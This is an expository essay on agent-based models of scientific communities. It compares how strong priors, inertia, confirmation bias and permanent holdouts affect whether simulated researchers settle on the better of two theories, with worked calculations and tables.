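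The theorem does not guarantee that the scientists will agree on the better theory. But in a run that is still undecided after 10,000 rounds, somebody is usually still testing that theory, and a strong prior in its favour makes her unlikely to stop. Many of these runs would therefore probably end in agreement on the better theory if they continued. With unlimited time, the cycle with strong priors might even be as reliable as the complete network. This is only a guess, since Zollman did not report longer simulations.

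He had a good reason to impose a limit, though. In 10,000 rounds, seven researchers run 70 million trials, and few real fields could wait that long for an answer. A shorter limit would be more realistic, but it would make strong priors look worse in every network. In the community where one person tests the better theory and the other six start with α = 3,000 and β = 4,000 for it, neither network would, with average luck, reach agreement within 400 rounds. Only the complete network would within 1,000, and both would within 10,000. The complete network's advantage at high weights may therefore hold only for a certain range of time limits.

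There is some direct evidence that the time limit affects which network looks best, although it comes from simulated researchers with weak priors. In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) simulated groups of 3 to 96 people, using success rates of 0.5 and 0.49. In the larger groups, the most accurate networks had about 35% of the possible links after 2,000 rounds, but closer to 20% after 10,000. Jonard and colleagues expect even sparser networks to do best over a still longer period.

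Results also depend on how a simulation is scored. Zollman counted a run as a success only if all seven researchers settled on the better theory, so a run in which six did so was a failure, just like one in which everyone was locked in to the worse theory. Jonard and colleagues instead measured the share of individuals who favoured the better option. In their groups of 48, a very sparse network and a dense one both averaged about 80% after 2,000 rounds. In the sparse network, most runs ended with roughly that share of people favouring the better option. In the dense one, everybody was right in about three-quarters of the runs and everybody was wrong in the rest. A divided group can still correct itself, because some of its members are producing results about the better option.

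## Slowness to switch theories

A researcher can be stubborn about what she works on while staying open-minded about what is true. Modellers call this inertia. She updates her estimates as usual but keeps working on her current theory until the rival has looked better for a set number of rounds. A strong prior, by contrast, makes her slow to conclude that the rival is better.

### One run of results, two kinds of stubbornness

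Suppose two researchers work on theory A, and both know that the rival, theory B, succeeds half the time. Both initially expect A to succeed 60% of the time. The first has a weak prior (α = 6 and β = 4) and switches only when B has looked better for three rounds. The second has a strong prior (α = 60 and β = 40) and switches as soon as B looks better. In each round, both researchers see the results of ten trials of A.

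| Round | Successes in ten trials of A | Estimate for A with a weak prior and inertia | Estimate for A with a strong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The first researcher, with the same weak prior but no inertia, would have left A after round 1. If nobody else was testing A, the nine successes in round 3 would never have happened. With inertia, she spends two rounds testing a theory she thinks is probably worse, then favors it again after seeing the third batch. The researcher with the strong prior never rates A below B.

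If round 3 had produced only four successes, the first researcher would have switched to B, while the second would have stayed for another seven rounds of four successes each. A strong prior keeps a researcher from switching only if it is large compared with the batches of data. With 1,000 trials a round and 400 successes, the second researcher would leave after the first round, while the first would still stay for three rounds.

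Inertia can also keep some researchers in a complete network working on a theory that they all agree looks worse. However, they will run out of patience at about the same time, and if the theory still looks worse then, they will all abandon it.

In Zollman's original set-up, a short wait would not be enough to show which theory is better. If three researchers test the better theory for ten more rounds, they add 30,000 trials. The standard error of their success rate is then about 0.003, still three times the gap between the theories. The extra trials mainly reduce the effect of very unlucky early results.

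### Frey and Šešelja's changes to the bandit model

Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, tested inertia in a modified version of Zollman's model. Their companion paper, *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, summarises the set-up and applies it to peptic ulcers.

Their first modification was to let the success rates change over time. The two theories start at 0.5 and 0.499 as usual. Every 100 rounds, the better theory's rate rises by a thousandth of its distance to 1, and the worse theory's rate falls by a thousandth of its distance to 0. The gap grows from 0.001 to about 0.01 after 1,000 rounds, 0.1 after 10,000, and 0.63 after 100,000, the longest they let a simulation run. They had in mind ulcer research, where the bacterial and acid theories looked about equally promising in the early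 twentieth century, but antibiotics now work in around 90% of cases and antacids in less than 30%.

This means lock-in always ends eventually. Suppose everyone drops the better theory at the start, when their estimate of it is 0.49, and their results with the worse theory slowly deteriorate. If they average everything they have seen, as Zollman's researchers do, their estimate of the worse theory falls below 0.49 after roughly 3,750 rounds, and they return to the better one. Frey and Šešelja therefore measured how long a community takes to agree on the better theory, instead of how often it does. They add that Zollman's communities with strong priors would also all reach the better theory in longer simulations.

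They then added three features that they could turn on or off:

- **Criticism.** When a researcher hears results from the rival theory that are better than she expected, the success rate of her own work moves a little further towards 1 if her theory is the better one, and towards 0 if it is the worse one. The idea is that critics expose errors.
- **Inertia.** She switches only after the rival has looked better for ten rounds.
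- **A margin.** She treats the theories as equally good unless her estimate for the rival is at least 0.1 higher.

The simulations ran each combination 10,000 times with groups of 4 to 11 researchers. Researchers in the cycle agreed on the better theory faster than those in the complete network only when they had neither inertia nor a margin. Adding either one removed or reversed the cycle's advantage. The results were similar when the success rates changed every 10 or every 500 rounds.

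On average, lock-in lasted longer in the complete network than on the cycle unless researchers had both inertia and criticism. With both, it was very short in every network, and shorter in the complete network than on the cycle. A complete network can be locked in for longer than a cycle and still finish as early, because good results reach everyone at once when the community returns to the better theory.

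Frey and Šešelja also noticed that introducing inertia could shorten lock-in by more than changing the network, probably because the community has a more accurate estimate of the better theory by the time it abandons it. Ten more batches of 1,000 trials reduce the typical error from about 0.016 to 0.005. The community in the example above needed 3,750 rounds to return to a theory it had abandoned at an estimate of 0.49, but it would need only about 900 if the estimate had been 0.497.

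The margin had the largest effect. If both theories had at least one supporter at the start, the community was never locked in to the worse one. But a margin of 0.1 is a hundred times the initial gap, and without criticism the true success rates take about 10,500 rounds to move that far apart. Researchers who average all their past results would need about twice as long to notice, and until then most of them have no reason to switch.

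The margin therefore works because, in the model, the theories always end up looking very different. If the rates stayed at 0.5 and 0.499, researchers with good data on both theories would never see a difference of 0.1, and a divided community would stay divided. Inertia does not have this problem, because someone who waits ten rounds will still switch to a theory that is better by only one success in a thousand, once her estimates are accurate enough to show it.

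### The ulcer case in this model

To check Zollman's suggestion that news of the misleading 1954 study spread too widely, Frey and Šešelja looked for simulated histories that resembled the real one. Research on ulcers lasted for at least 90 years, and for about 30 of them nearly everyone worked on the acid theory. They therefore kept only the runs in which the community was locked in for some of the time, but less than a third of it. About 7% of the runs on the cycle qualified (21,705 of 309,932), compared with 0.6% on the complete network (1,802 of 310,010).

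Frey and Šešelja concluded that wide sharing was probably not to blame, and that a lack of criticism or of caution was more likely. The first conclusion seems too strong. Sparse networks produce long periods of disagreement, so a filter that requires a long disagreement will favour sparse networks. We can't infer from this whether a well-connected group of gastroenterologists would have done better by sharing less. Frey and Šešelja describe the exercise as a first step, and they had not yet matched the model's group sizes or rounds to the history.

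### Reasons to wait

Frey and Šešelja call inertia rational and give two reasons. If a scientist can't yet tell whether her theory will prove acceptable, she should try to develop it further before she abandons it. Switching may also require her to learn a new field and buy new equipment. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2019) adds that she should first be sure that nobody can resolve the theory's anomalies. It notes that she can delay switching for these reasons even after losing some confidence that the theory is true.

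These reasons support different rules. If an anomaly may soon have a solution, or a bad result may have been a fluke, waiting makes sense. But retraining takes as much effort after ten rounds of waiting as before, so that effort is a reason to require a larger improvement before switching, as the margin does. The argument about undeveloped potential also applies to the rival theory, which may have had even less attention.

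Neither reason determines how long to wait. Inertia at least comes with a deadline, unlike Lakatos's rule, but Feyerabend's objection to deadlines still applies.

### Theories made of arguments

Borg and colleagues also tested cautious switching in a model that does not use a bandit. Three rival theories each consist of 85 arguments, which researchers discover gradually by working on the theory. An argument in one theory can undermine an argument in another, and further work may uncover a defence. One theory is the best because it has an answer to every objection, but it may appear to have many anomalies until researchers find those answers.

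The researchers work in teams of five, and the teams exchange findings on a cycle, a wheel or a complete network. In the cautious version, a researcher switches theories only after she has judged a rival theory better on ten occasions, and only if it is better by a margin of about a tenth.

This caution helped only in a complete network where everyone preferred the theory with the most successfully defended arguments. Borg and colleagues also tried three other standards, including the smallest number of unanswered objections and the smallest share of them. Caution made no difference or made things worse in the complete network under these three standards, and in the sparser networks under any standard. The complete network was always the most successful. Since they introduced the wait and the margin together, their results don't show what inertia would do alone.

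Counting defended arguments was the only standard that benefited from caution, and it was the least successful of the four. It favours whichever theory people have developed most, so a theory with an early lead can attract everyone. Waiting probably counteracts this. Counting unanswered objections instead favours neglected theories, because nobody has yet looked for their problems, and this may keep some researchers on them even if everyone switches readily. The design of the simulations also put cautious researchers at a disadvantage, because each run ended when researchers had fully explored one theory, which left those who hesitated less time to reach the right one.

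### Searching a landscape with many peaks

In the models so far, researchers choose between a few fixed theories. In practice, researchers are often improving a method with many parts, where changing one part affects how well the others work. Modellers picture this as a landscape in which each location is a possible version of the method, its height is that version's quality, and neighbouring locations are versions that differ in one part.

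A local peak is a version that no single change can improve, although a very different version may be better. Suppose a method scores 6 out of 10. Changing either its measuring instrument or its statistical test lowers the score to 4, but changing both raises it to 9. A researcher who tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never get from 6 to 9.

Boroomand and Smaldino (2023), in *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*, simulated teams of 100 people on such landscapes. A solution has 20 parts, each with two settings, so there are about a million possible solutions. Each part contributes to the score independently in simple problems, but in complex ones its contribution also depends on ten other parts, which creates many local peaks.

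At every step, each person looks at her contacts' solutions and copies the best one if it is better than hers. Otherwise she tries a random change to one part of her own solution, and keeps it if it helps. Boroomand and Smaldino then gave people a preference for their own solutions, so each person copied a contact's solution only if it beat her own by a certain amount. This amount varied from person to person, up to 0.5 on a scale where the best possible solution scores 1.

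On complex problems, teams with a stronger preference for their own solutions found better ones, though they took longer and tried more changes. On simple problems, the preference only wasted time and effort, because anyone can reach the best solution by making one improvement after another.

The scoring helps to explain the benefit. Boroomand and Smaldino raised each raw score to the eighth power, which leaves all but the best solutions with scores close to zero. Someone who requires an improvement of 0.25 and whose solution has 60% of the highest raw score won't copy a colleague until the colleague's solution reaches about 85%. Teams of such people ignore mediocre early solutions and keep searching separately until somebody finds a very good one.

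Everyone sees exactly how good each solution is, so luck in the data plays no part, unlike in the bandit model, and a person who copies a better solution is right that it is better. The harm comes from when she stops searching around her own solution. If she leaves a low slope too early, she may have been the only person climbing towards a high peak, in which case nobody will find out how high it was. If she stays too long after reaching a low peak, she keeps trying single changes that cannot help, when she could be exploring around a colleague's better solution.

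Refusing to copy doesn't help anyone get off a low peak. Boroomand and Smaldino also simulated risk-takers, who could change up to five parts at once and so jump from one peak to another. The risk-takers found better solutions than people who changed one part at a time, and they did even better when they preferred their own solutions.

Unlike strong priors in Zollman's experiment, this preference didn't make dense networks the better choice. Sparser networks still found better solutions to complex problems, and the preference seemed to slow them the most. But when people often failed to copy parts of a colleague's solution, dense networks could do better, because the errors kept solutions varied and the many links spread the good ones.

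Another model suggests that a community needs only some of its members to learn slowly. In 1991 the organisation theorist James March simulated firms whose members learn from the firm's shared beliefs while the firm learns from them. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* recounts that firms did better when their members adopted the shared beliefs more slowly, but that a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than either kind alone.

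Real people may resist copying more than simulated ones do. The same review describes a 2008 experiment in which partly connected groups did better than fully connected ones on problems with several local peaks, and a larger 2012 experiment that found the opposite. In the later experiment, people in the fully connected groups kept trying different solutions even though they could see everyone else's. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) still describes the earlier findings on complex problems as contradictory. If people already avoid duplicating each other's work, making them more attached to their own solutions would probably help less than the simulations suggest.

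## Confirmation bias in network models

A researcher with confirmation bias accepts results more readily when they fit her beliefs, so some evidence never affects those beliefs, whereas a researcher with a strong prior or inertia takes account of every result she sees. When Gabriel and O'Connor added confirmation bias to the bandit model, a moderate form made their simulated communities more likely to agree on the better theory, while a stricter form split them into lasting camps.

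### A rule for rejecting surprising results

Researchers choose theories, run trials and share results as in Zollman's model. Each researcher then considers every colleague's result separately and works out λ, the probability she would have given to exactly that number of successes. For s successes in n trials,

λ = C(n, s) × B(α+s, β+n−s) / B(α, β),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to pick s trials out of n, B is the beta function, and α and β describe her current belief about the theory. The formula averages the chance of s successes over all the success rates she considers possible, giving more weight to the ones she finds plausible.

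She accepts the result with probability λ^t, where t measures her intolerance. If λ is 0.1, she accepts it with probability 0.56 when t is 0.25, 0.32 when t is 0.5, and 0.18 when t is 0.75. When t is 0, she accepts everything, as in the ordinary model. She updates fully on accepted results by Bayes' rule and ignores rejected ones. She always accepts her own results.

Researchers with stronger beliefs reject more evidence. Suppose two researchers expect a theory to succeed half the time, and a colleague reports 650 successes in 1,000 trials. The one whose α and β are both 50 considers this result about twelve times less likely than the one whose α and β are both 2, so she is more likely to dismiss it. Gabriel and O'Connor point out that this matches experiments in which people showed more confirmation bias about beliefs they held more confidently.

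Unlike bias in the everyday sense, the rule makes researchers more likely to reject surprising results whether or not they are welcome. A researcher who is sure that her favourite theory succeeds half the time is as likely to reject 532 successes in 1,000 trials as 468.

### More correct agreement, but later

The main simulations used the standard hard problem, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.499 and weak priors. Gabriel and O'Connor ran each setting 1,000 times, each time until all the researchers agreed. Communities agreed on the better theory more often as t increased, in every kind of network tested. *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, their 2026 chapter for people learning to build such models, reports the same pattern in a simpler version where 3 to 11 researchers all see each other's results.

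The proposed explanation, familiar from strong priors, is that a researcher who favours the better theory rejects many of the unfavourable results about it, so she keeps testing it for longer. The extra testing makes up for the evidence the community ignores, despite a theorem that free evidence is always worth having.

Biased groups also take longer to agree. In the simulations in Gabriel and O'Connor's chapter, every unbiased group agreed within 10,000 rounds. With t at 0.25 or 0.5, more than 99% of groups agreed within 20,000 rounds. With t at 0.75, up to 5% were still divided after 30,000.

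Confirmation bias can do little to help groups on easier problems. If the worse theory succeeds 47.5% of the time instead of 49.9%, nearly every group finds the better one without any bias. Large groups also rarely fail. In random networks where each pair of researchers had an even chance of being linked, and t was 0.25, groups of 4 agreed on the better theory in 75.7% of runs and groups of 25 in 99.7%.

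### Cutoffs and polarization

In the stricter version, a researcher discards every result whose probability falls below a cutoff. Gabriel and O'Connor tested this on random networks. As they raised the cutoff, more communities polarized, so fewer reached agreement on either the better theory or the worse one. In a polarized community, some members settled on one theory and some on the other, and neither side's results could persuade the other any more. At the strictest settings, communities almost always polarized.

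Polarization might still be better than lock-in if it left more people with the right belief. Mild cutoffs often left slightly more people favouring the better theory than no bias did, because they prevented some early agreement on the worse one. But stricter cutoffs left fewer people favouring the better theory.

An example shows why the two versions behave so differently. Suppose a researcher works on the worse theory and has a vague, unfavourable belief about the better one (α = 1, β = 3). A colleague tests the better theory and reports 500 successes in 1,000 trials. The table shows how likely the researcher is to accept this result, and to accept another like it after accepting the first. The last column uses an illustrative cutoff of 0.001.

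| Her belief about the better theory | λ | Accepts if t = 0.25 | Accepts if t = 0.5 | Accepts if t = 0.75 | With a cutoff of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 3 | 0.00075 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.5% | Discards it |
| α = 501, β = 503 | 0.018 | 37% | 13% | 4.9% | Accepts it |

Rejecting a result leaves her belief about the better theory unchanged, so her chance of accepting the next result stays the same. If that chance is 0.5% a round, she will accept a result after about 220 rounds on average. Her estimate then jumps from 0.25 to 0.499, and similar results no longer surprise her. As long as her colleague keeps testing the theory, she will go on accepting some of the evidence, and her estimate will approach the true rate.

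With the cutoff, she rejects today's result and her belief stays the same, so she will reject an identical result tomorrow and every day after that. She would accept only a batch with 422 successes or fewer, which a theory that succeeds half the time produces about once in two million batches. She could therefore learn from her colleague only after a result that made the better theory look much worse than it is.

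So any fixed chance of acceptance, however small, eventually ends the disagreement, but this can take a long time. At 0.5% a round, the colleague has to run about 220,000 trials before the researcher takes notice of any of them. In a field that can afford only a few dozen large experiments, the two kinds of bias would look much the same.

It is unclear how strict the cutoffs in the simulations were. Gabriel and O'Connor report that cutoffs of 20% to 30% did best "by a hair". But a researcher who expects a success rate near one half never gives any exact number of successes in 1,000 trials a probability above about 2.5%. A cutoff of 20% on this probability, λ, would make her discard everything her colleagues sent. The simulations may have used another measure, such as the probability of a result at least as surprising as the one reported. The argument about trapped beliefs would still apply,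 but one can't use these percentages to say how much bias is too much.

### Bias or lost communication

The low probability of any exact count also affects the moderate version. Each of the 1,001 possible outcomes of a test is unlikely by itself, as Gabriel and O'Connor mention in a note, so even a completely open-minded researcher rejects most of what her colleagues tell her.

Take someone with no idea how well a theory works, who considers every number of successes from 0 to 1,000 equally likely. For her, λ is about 0.001 whatever the result. She can't be biased for or against any of them, but she still rejects most. At the other extreme, someone who knows that the true rate is 0.5 is rarely surprised, and she rejects most of them too:

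| Researcher | Share of results accepted if t = 0.25 | If t = 0.5 | If t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers every count equally likely | 18% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Knows the true rate is 0.5 | 36% | 13% | 5% |

Very little of this rejection depends on what the results are. With t at 0.25, the well-informed researcher rejects about 64 of every 100 results, and she would reject 60 even if every result were 500 successes, the number she considers most likely.

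In a complete network of six, each person receives five colleagues' results a round. Even if everyone knew the true rates, each person would accept fewer than two of these on average with t at 0.25, and about one every four rounds with t at 0.75. On a cycle without bias, each person would receive and accept two a round. Moderate bias can therefore reduce the evidence people accept from others in a complete network to about what they would accept on a cycle, or much less. Different people also reject different results, so they end up with different evidence, which was probably the main advantage of the cycle in Zollman's simulations.

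This suggests that much of the benefit is the Zollman effect in another form. Gabriel and O'Connor say that bias reduces social influence in much the same way as removing links. An exercise in their chapter also supports this reading. When each researcher runs only 10 trials a round, bias helps less, even though the problem is harder. They explain that there are now only 11 possible outcomes, each more likely, so researchers with the same t reject fewer results. With t at 0.5, the open-minded researcher in the table would accept 30% of results instead of 3%. The exercise is not a clean test, since smaller batches also change how fast everyone learns.

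When Gabriel and O'Connor also let researchers reject their own results by the same rule, the share of groups of 4 that agreed on the better theory rose from 75.7% to 81.9%. Larger groups also improved, but by less. Rejecting one's own results does not reduce communication, so lost communication can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a researcher who ignores her own bad results keeps testing her theory for longer, much as she would under inertia.

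One could separate the two effects by comparing biased researchers with researchers who reject the same share of their colleagues' results at random, but neither the paper nor the chapter reports such a comparison. If random rejection worked as well, the simulations would show that a community can benefit when its members miss some of each other's results, but not that bias is a good way to choose which results to reject.

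Bias would probably do worse than random rejection in one respect, because the people who most need the evidence are the least likely to accept it. With t at 0.5, the mistaken researcher in the earlier example accepts about 3% of typical results for the better theory, while someone with an accurate, well-supported belief accepts 13%. Under random rejection, both would accept the same share, and no one could become trapped as people can under the cutoff.

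### A version that ignores exact counts

In Gabriel and O'Connor's other version of moderate bias, a researcher considers only which theory a result supports, which avoids the problem of improbable counts. She accepts results that support theory B with probability P^t, where P is the probability, given her current beliefs, that B would have more successes than A in 1,000 trials of each. She treats results that support A in the corresponding way. This "coarse-grained" rule is biased in the everyday sense, since she accepts results that favor her own theory more readily than results that count against it. Again, more bias led to more agreement on the better theory.

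This strengthens the case for bias but doesn't settle it, because researchers still lose a lot of information. With t at 0.5, a researcher who thinks the theories are equally good rejects about 30% of the results for each. The amount of bias also changes as she learns. Suppose she knows that A succeeds 49.9% of the time and has the vague belief about B from the earlier example, with α = 1 and β = 3. She is then strongly biased, accepting about 35% of the results that support B and 94% of those that support A.

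But once a researcher has good data on both theories, her bias almost disappears. Single batches are so noisy that even someone who knew both true rates would give B only a 51% chance of winning the next comparison. She would reject close to 30% of the results favoring each theory. In this version of the model, researchers are heavily biased while they know little, and later reject results for both theories at almost the same rate. The simulations don't show which of these helps.

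### Bias that discards nothing

In two other models, people receive every message, but biased people give some messages less weight. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, simulated groups that discuss a yes-or-no question. At each step, one person presents an argument for the side she favours, and the others revise their beliefs. How strong the argument seems to a biased listener depends partly on what she already believes.

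For example, suppose a listener is 80% confident of her view and has a medium level of bias (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). She hears an argument that favours the other side by two to one. An unbiased person would drop to 67%, but she treats the argument as favouring the other side by only four to three and drops to 75%. If the argument favours her own side by two to one, she treats it as three to one. If she starts at 95%, the formula raises her confidence to about 96% after an argument that should lower it.

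Baccini and colleagues simulated each setting 30,000 times, with groups of 11 to 501 people whose average belief leaned towards the truth. Before the discussion, the majority was right in about 84% of groups. After an unbiased discussion, it was right in 65% of groups of 11 and 52% of groups of 501. When everyone was equally biased, more bias made the majority right more often in small groups, though never more often than before the discussion, and made no clear difference in large groups.

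Baccini and colleagues conclude that bias helped "for the wrong reasons". It made people less willing to change their minds, which helped because the majority was usually right at the start and discussion made things worse. Bias did not produce the useful exchange of arguments that the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber expect from biased people who disagree.

This shows that bias can protect a group even when nobody discards a message. But we can learn little about lock-in from it, because nobody in the model gathers new evidence, so prolonging the disagreement can't lead to better tests of either side. The effect of bias also depends on who is biased, which Gabriel and O'Connor did not examine because all their researchers had the same bias parameter, t. Groups did better than unbiased ones when the people who started on the right side were more biased than their opponents, and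 worse when those who started on the wrong side were more biased.

Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024), in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, came closer to isolating bias in a bandit model. Their agents see every outcome in the group and move their estimate of the tried option's value part of the way towards each one. Unbiased agents move 10% of the way. Biased agents move 15% of the way towards outcomes that confirm their latest choice and 5% towards those that count against it. An outcome confirms the choice if the chosen option succeeds or the other one fails, no matter who tried it. The two rates average 10%, so the biased agents do not simply learn more slowly.

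Biased groups earned more than unbiased ones in most conditions. The exceptions were lone agents and groups of two or three, mainly when both options were good. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.7, agents in unbiased groups of five ended with an 84% chance of choosing the better option. A mild bias, with the three-to-one ratio just described, raised this to 95%. A nine-to-one ratio raised it only to 87%, and in groups of two it reduced the chance from 85% to 69%, partly because the two agents often came to prefer different options.

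So bias can help even when nobody loses any information, though for a different reason than in Gabriel and O'Connor's model. Bergerot and colleagues assume that agents choose partly at random, but pick their preferred option more consistently when their estimates of the two options are further apart. Bias exaggerates the difference between the estimates, which makes agents more decisive. In their model, an agent who estimates both options correctly picks the better one about 83% of the time, and one who thinks the difference is twice as large as it is picks it 96% of the time.

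The researchers in Gabriel and O'Connor's model would gain nothing from this, because they always work on the theory they rate higher, however small the difference. Their theories' success rates also differ by 0.001 instead of 0.2. A community that has settled on the worse theory needs someone to keep testing the alternative, but the bias in Bergerot and colleagues' model makes agents try the alternative less often.

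## Holdouts who never change their minds

A permanent holdout is a researcher who keeps working on one theory whatever the results are. Modellers usually study strong priors, inertia and confirmation bias in forms that make everyone in a community somewhat slower to switch theories. By contrast, a few permanent holdouts among open-minded colleagues keep producing results about their theory, and their colleagues can act on those results straight away.

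Suppose that one of seven researchers in a complete network tests the better theory, and that everyone knows the worse one succeeds 49.9% of the time. If the other six have the strong priors used earlier (α = 3,000 and β = 4,000), they need about 493 rounds to switch to the better theory. If they have weak priors and the tester is a permanent holdout, they spend roughly 120 rounds on the worse theory on average, in several spells, before they abandon it for good. But if the tester also has a weak prior and can switch, she will probably give up the better theory after a run of bad results, and then nobody will return to it.

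### An honest holdout for the better theory

The steps below derive what one holdout can guarantee in the basic bandit model. She tests the better theory every round and reports all her results. A chain of contacts links everyone in the community, and the others work on whichever theory they rate higher.

1. Her neighbours see 1,000 new trials of the better theory in every round. Their estimates of it approach 0.5, however pessimistic they were at the start.
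2. Suppose one of these neighbours kept returning to the worse theory forever. Her own trials would bring her estimate of it to 0.499, so she would eventually rate the better theory higher and stop returning. She must therefore leave the worse theory for good at some point.
3. From then on she tests the better theory in every round, and her other neighbours receive the same endless supply of results from her.
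4. The same reasoning applies to those neighbours, and then to theirs, until everyone works on the better theory.

The last step of Bala and Goyal's proof about infinite communities works the same way. But in a finite community, as they point out, some run of failures would make even the most optimistic researcher give up. A permanent holdout removes this risk because she doesn't respond to failures.

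The community needs a holdout only to correct scientists who underrate the better theory, because those who overrate the worse one discover their mistake by working on it.

The guaranteed outcome can take any amount of time. Strong priors and inertia among her colleagues delay it without changing it, but the margin of 0.1 and the strict cutoffs described earlier can prevent it altogether.

### A holdout for the worse theory

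If the holdout works on the worse theory, her colleagues learn that it succeeds 49.9% of the time. If they have already abandoned the better theory, estimating that it succeeds only 49% of the time, her results confirm their decision and the community stays locked into the worse theory.

A holdout who keeps testing the worse theory can even make lock-in on it more likely. Suppose that everyone else starts with weak priors, expecting the better theory to succeed 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. Without her, nobody would test the worse theory. The estimate for the better one would settle near 0.5, well above 0.4, and the community would almost certainly stay with it. With her, the estimate for the worse theory soon rises to about 0.499, so a slightly unlucky round can make the better theory look worse. Six colleagues testing the better theory will measure a success rate of 0.495 or lower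 in their first round about one time in five. They would then probably switch to the worse theory, and they might never switch back.

The holdout's accurate results make her colleagues' beliefs about her theory more accurate too. This is a problem because they had avoided adopting the theory only by underrating it.

### The price of insurance

Nobody knows in advance which theory is better, so a community that wants to guarantee finding out needs a holdout on each. Everyone else then learns both theories' success rates and settles on the better one. The holdout on the worse theory never switches, and her work is permanently wasted.

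If the two theories' success rates differ by 0.001 and each scientist runs 1,000 trials a round, a holdout using the worse theory achieves 499 successes on average instead of 500. She loses one success a round, or 10,000 over 10,000 rounds. A community of seven locked in to the worse theory would lose seven a round, or 70,000 over the same period. Both losses are small beside the 35 million successes that seven people would achieve with the better theory in that time.

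Whether holdouts help overall depends on the probability of lock-in, q. In a community of n researchers, lock-in loses an average of q × n successes a round without holdouts, while the community loses one a round with them. Ignoring the early rounds, holdouts therefore reduce the average loss if q is greater than 1/n. The size of the gap doesn't change this threshold, because it affects both losses equally.

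Here is the calculation for three kinds of community whose failure rates appeared earlier, from simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues (the first row) and by Gabriel and O'Connor (the other two):

| Community | Runs that ended on the worse theory | Average loss per round without holdouts | Loss per round with a holdout on each theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers, complete network | 0.88% | 0.88 | 1 |
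| 25 researchers, random network, mild confirmation bias | 0.3% | 0.08 | 1 |
| 4 researchers, random network, mild confirmation bias | 24.3% | 0.97 | 1 |

Permanent holdouts would not quite make up for the successes they lose in any of these communities. Larger groups need them less, since adding researchers lowers the risk of lock-in faster than it raises the losses lock-in would cause. In Bala and Goyal's simulations of people arranged in a ring, the probability of ending up with the worse option fell roughly exponentially as the ring grew. Holdouts are also harder to justify when the problem is easier. With a gap of 0.1, the holdout on the worse option would lose 100 successes a round to prevent a mistake that hardly any community makes.

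The calculation changes if other people rely on the answer. If 25 researchers are choosing a treatment that 10,000 doctors will then use equally often, lock-in also affects the doctors' patients. At a risk of 0.3%, lock-in would mean losing about 30 successes a round on average, compared with one lost through the wasted holdout. This is probably the best argument for paying somebody to persist with an unpopular theory, and it applies mainly to research with many users.

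The number of theories matters too. With ten theories, the community would need ten holdouts and waste nine of them. A field of seven people couldn't do this. Counting successes also leaves out harms such as the loss of public trust that the philosopher Carlos Santana fears when stubborn scientists oppose a consensus.

A strong prior may serve a research community better than a permanent refusal to change one's mind. In an earlier example, a lone researcher with a strong prior had less than a 2% chance of ever abandoning the better theory, compared with no chance for a permanent holdout. A researcher with an equally strong prior in favour of the worse theory eventually gives it up if her colleagues keep testing the better one. If she were a permanent holdout instead, the community would have one fewer success in every round after the point at which she would have switched.

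However, the worse theory may not stay worse. A treatment can lose its effect as bacteria become resistant, or a new instrument can make an old method practical. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, in *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, argue that people are slower to learn that conditions have changed if they all take the best current action. In such a field, the second holdout also helps others notice a change. The basic model can't measure this benefit because its success rates are fixed.

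### Holdouts whose results go unread or unreported

The derivation depends on colleagues reading the holdout's results. If nobody does, her results can't change anyone's mind. If they all read only one batch in ten, they need about ten times as long to learn from her. In a sparse network, though, a single reader can be enough, because that reader will eventually work on the better theory herself and produce results that other people read.

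Colleagues may understandably ignore a holdout. They know that she would work on her theory whatever happened, so her choice of theory is no evidence that it is good. But her trials are as informative as anyone else's, and if colleagues ignore her data because of her attitude, they lose the only benefit of having her.

Selective reporting is more dangerous. Suppose a holdout for the worse theory publishes a batch of 1,000 trials only if it contains at least 500 successes. She publishes about 49% of her batches, and the published batches average 512 successes. Even if every published result is genuine, anyone who takes them at face value will conclude that the worse theory succeeds 51.2% of the time, more often than the better one.

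Colleagues can correct this by testing the worse theory themselves, but the holdout's selection offsets the work of nearly six of them. Relative to a success rate of 0.5, her published results contain about 5.8 extra successes a round on average, while each honest colleague who tests the worse theory finds one too few.

In a complete network of seven where everyone knows that the better theory succeeds half the time, the other six would never settle on either theory. They would try the worse theory, abandon it after disappointing results, and return to it as the holdout's good results accumulated. In the long run, they would spend about 97% of their time on the worse theory. In a community of 100, the figure would be about 6%, because people would produce many more honest results whenever they tried the worse theory.

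An honest holdout for the better theory wouldn't help here, because everybody already knows how well that theory works; the mistake is about the other one. A holdout for the worse theory can keep her colleagues on it once they know how good the better one is, but only if she slants her reports. Holman and Bruner conclude in *The problem of intransigently biased agents* that one such agent prevents a community of honest researchers from ever converging to the truth.

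### Recruits

A holdout may also train students or persuade colleagues to become holdouts themselves. This does little harm if her theory is the better one, since they would have adopted it anyway. If it is the worse one, each permanent recruit loses the community another success per round. With five recruits, the community loses six successes a round instead of one, and keeping holdouts as insurance against lock-in is worthwhile only if the risk of lock-in is greater than 6/n.

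A larger group also has more influence over people who are still undecided. One set of simulations placed 1,681 people on a grid and gave each one of five opinions, numbered 1 to 5. Some of those with opinions 1 and 5 were dogmatists who never changed their minds. Everyone else occasionally adopted a neighbour's opinion, but was less likely to if it was far from their own. In most versions, people who could remember holding only one opinion gradually became impossible to persuade, so the dogmatists could turn others into dogmatists.

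When the two extreme groups had equal numbers of dogmatists, each ended with about 38% of the population after starting with 20%. When group 5 had 1.8 times as many dogmatists as group 1, it finished with more followers in over 98% of runs. With twice as many, it ended with more than half the population on average. Adding more dogmatists brought smaller gains once the ratio passed about 2.5.

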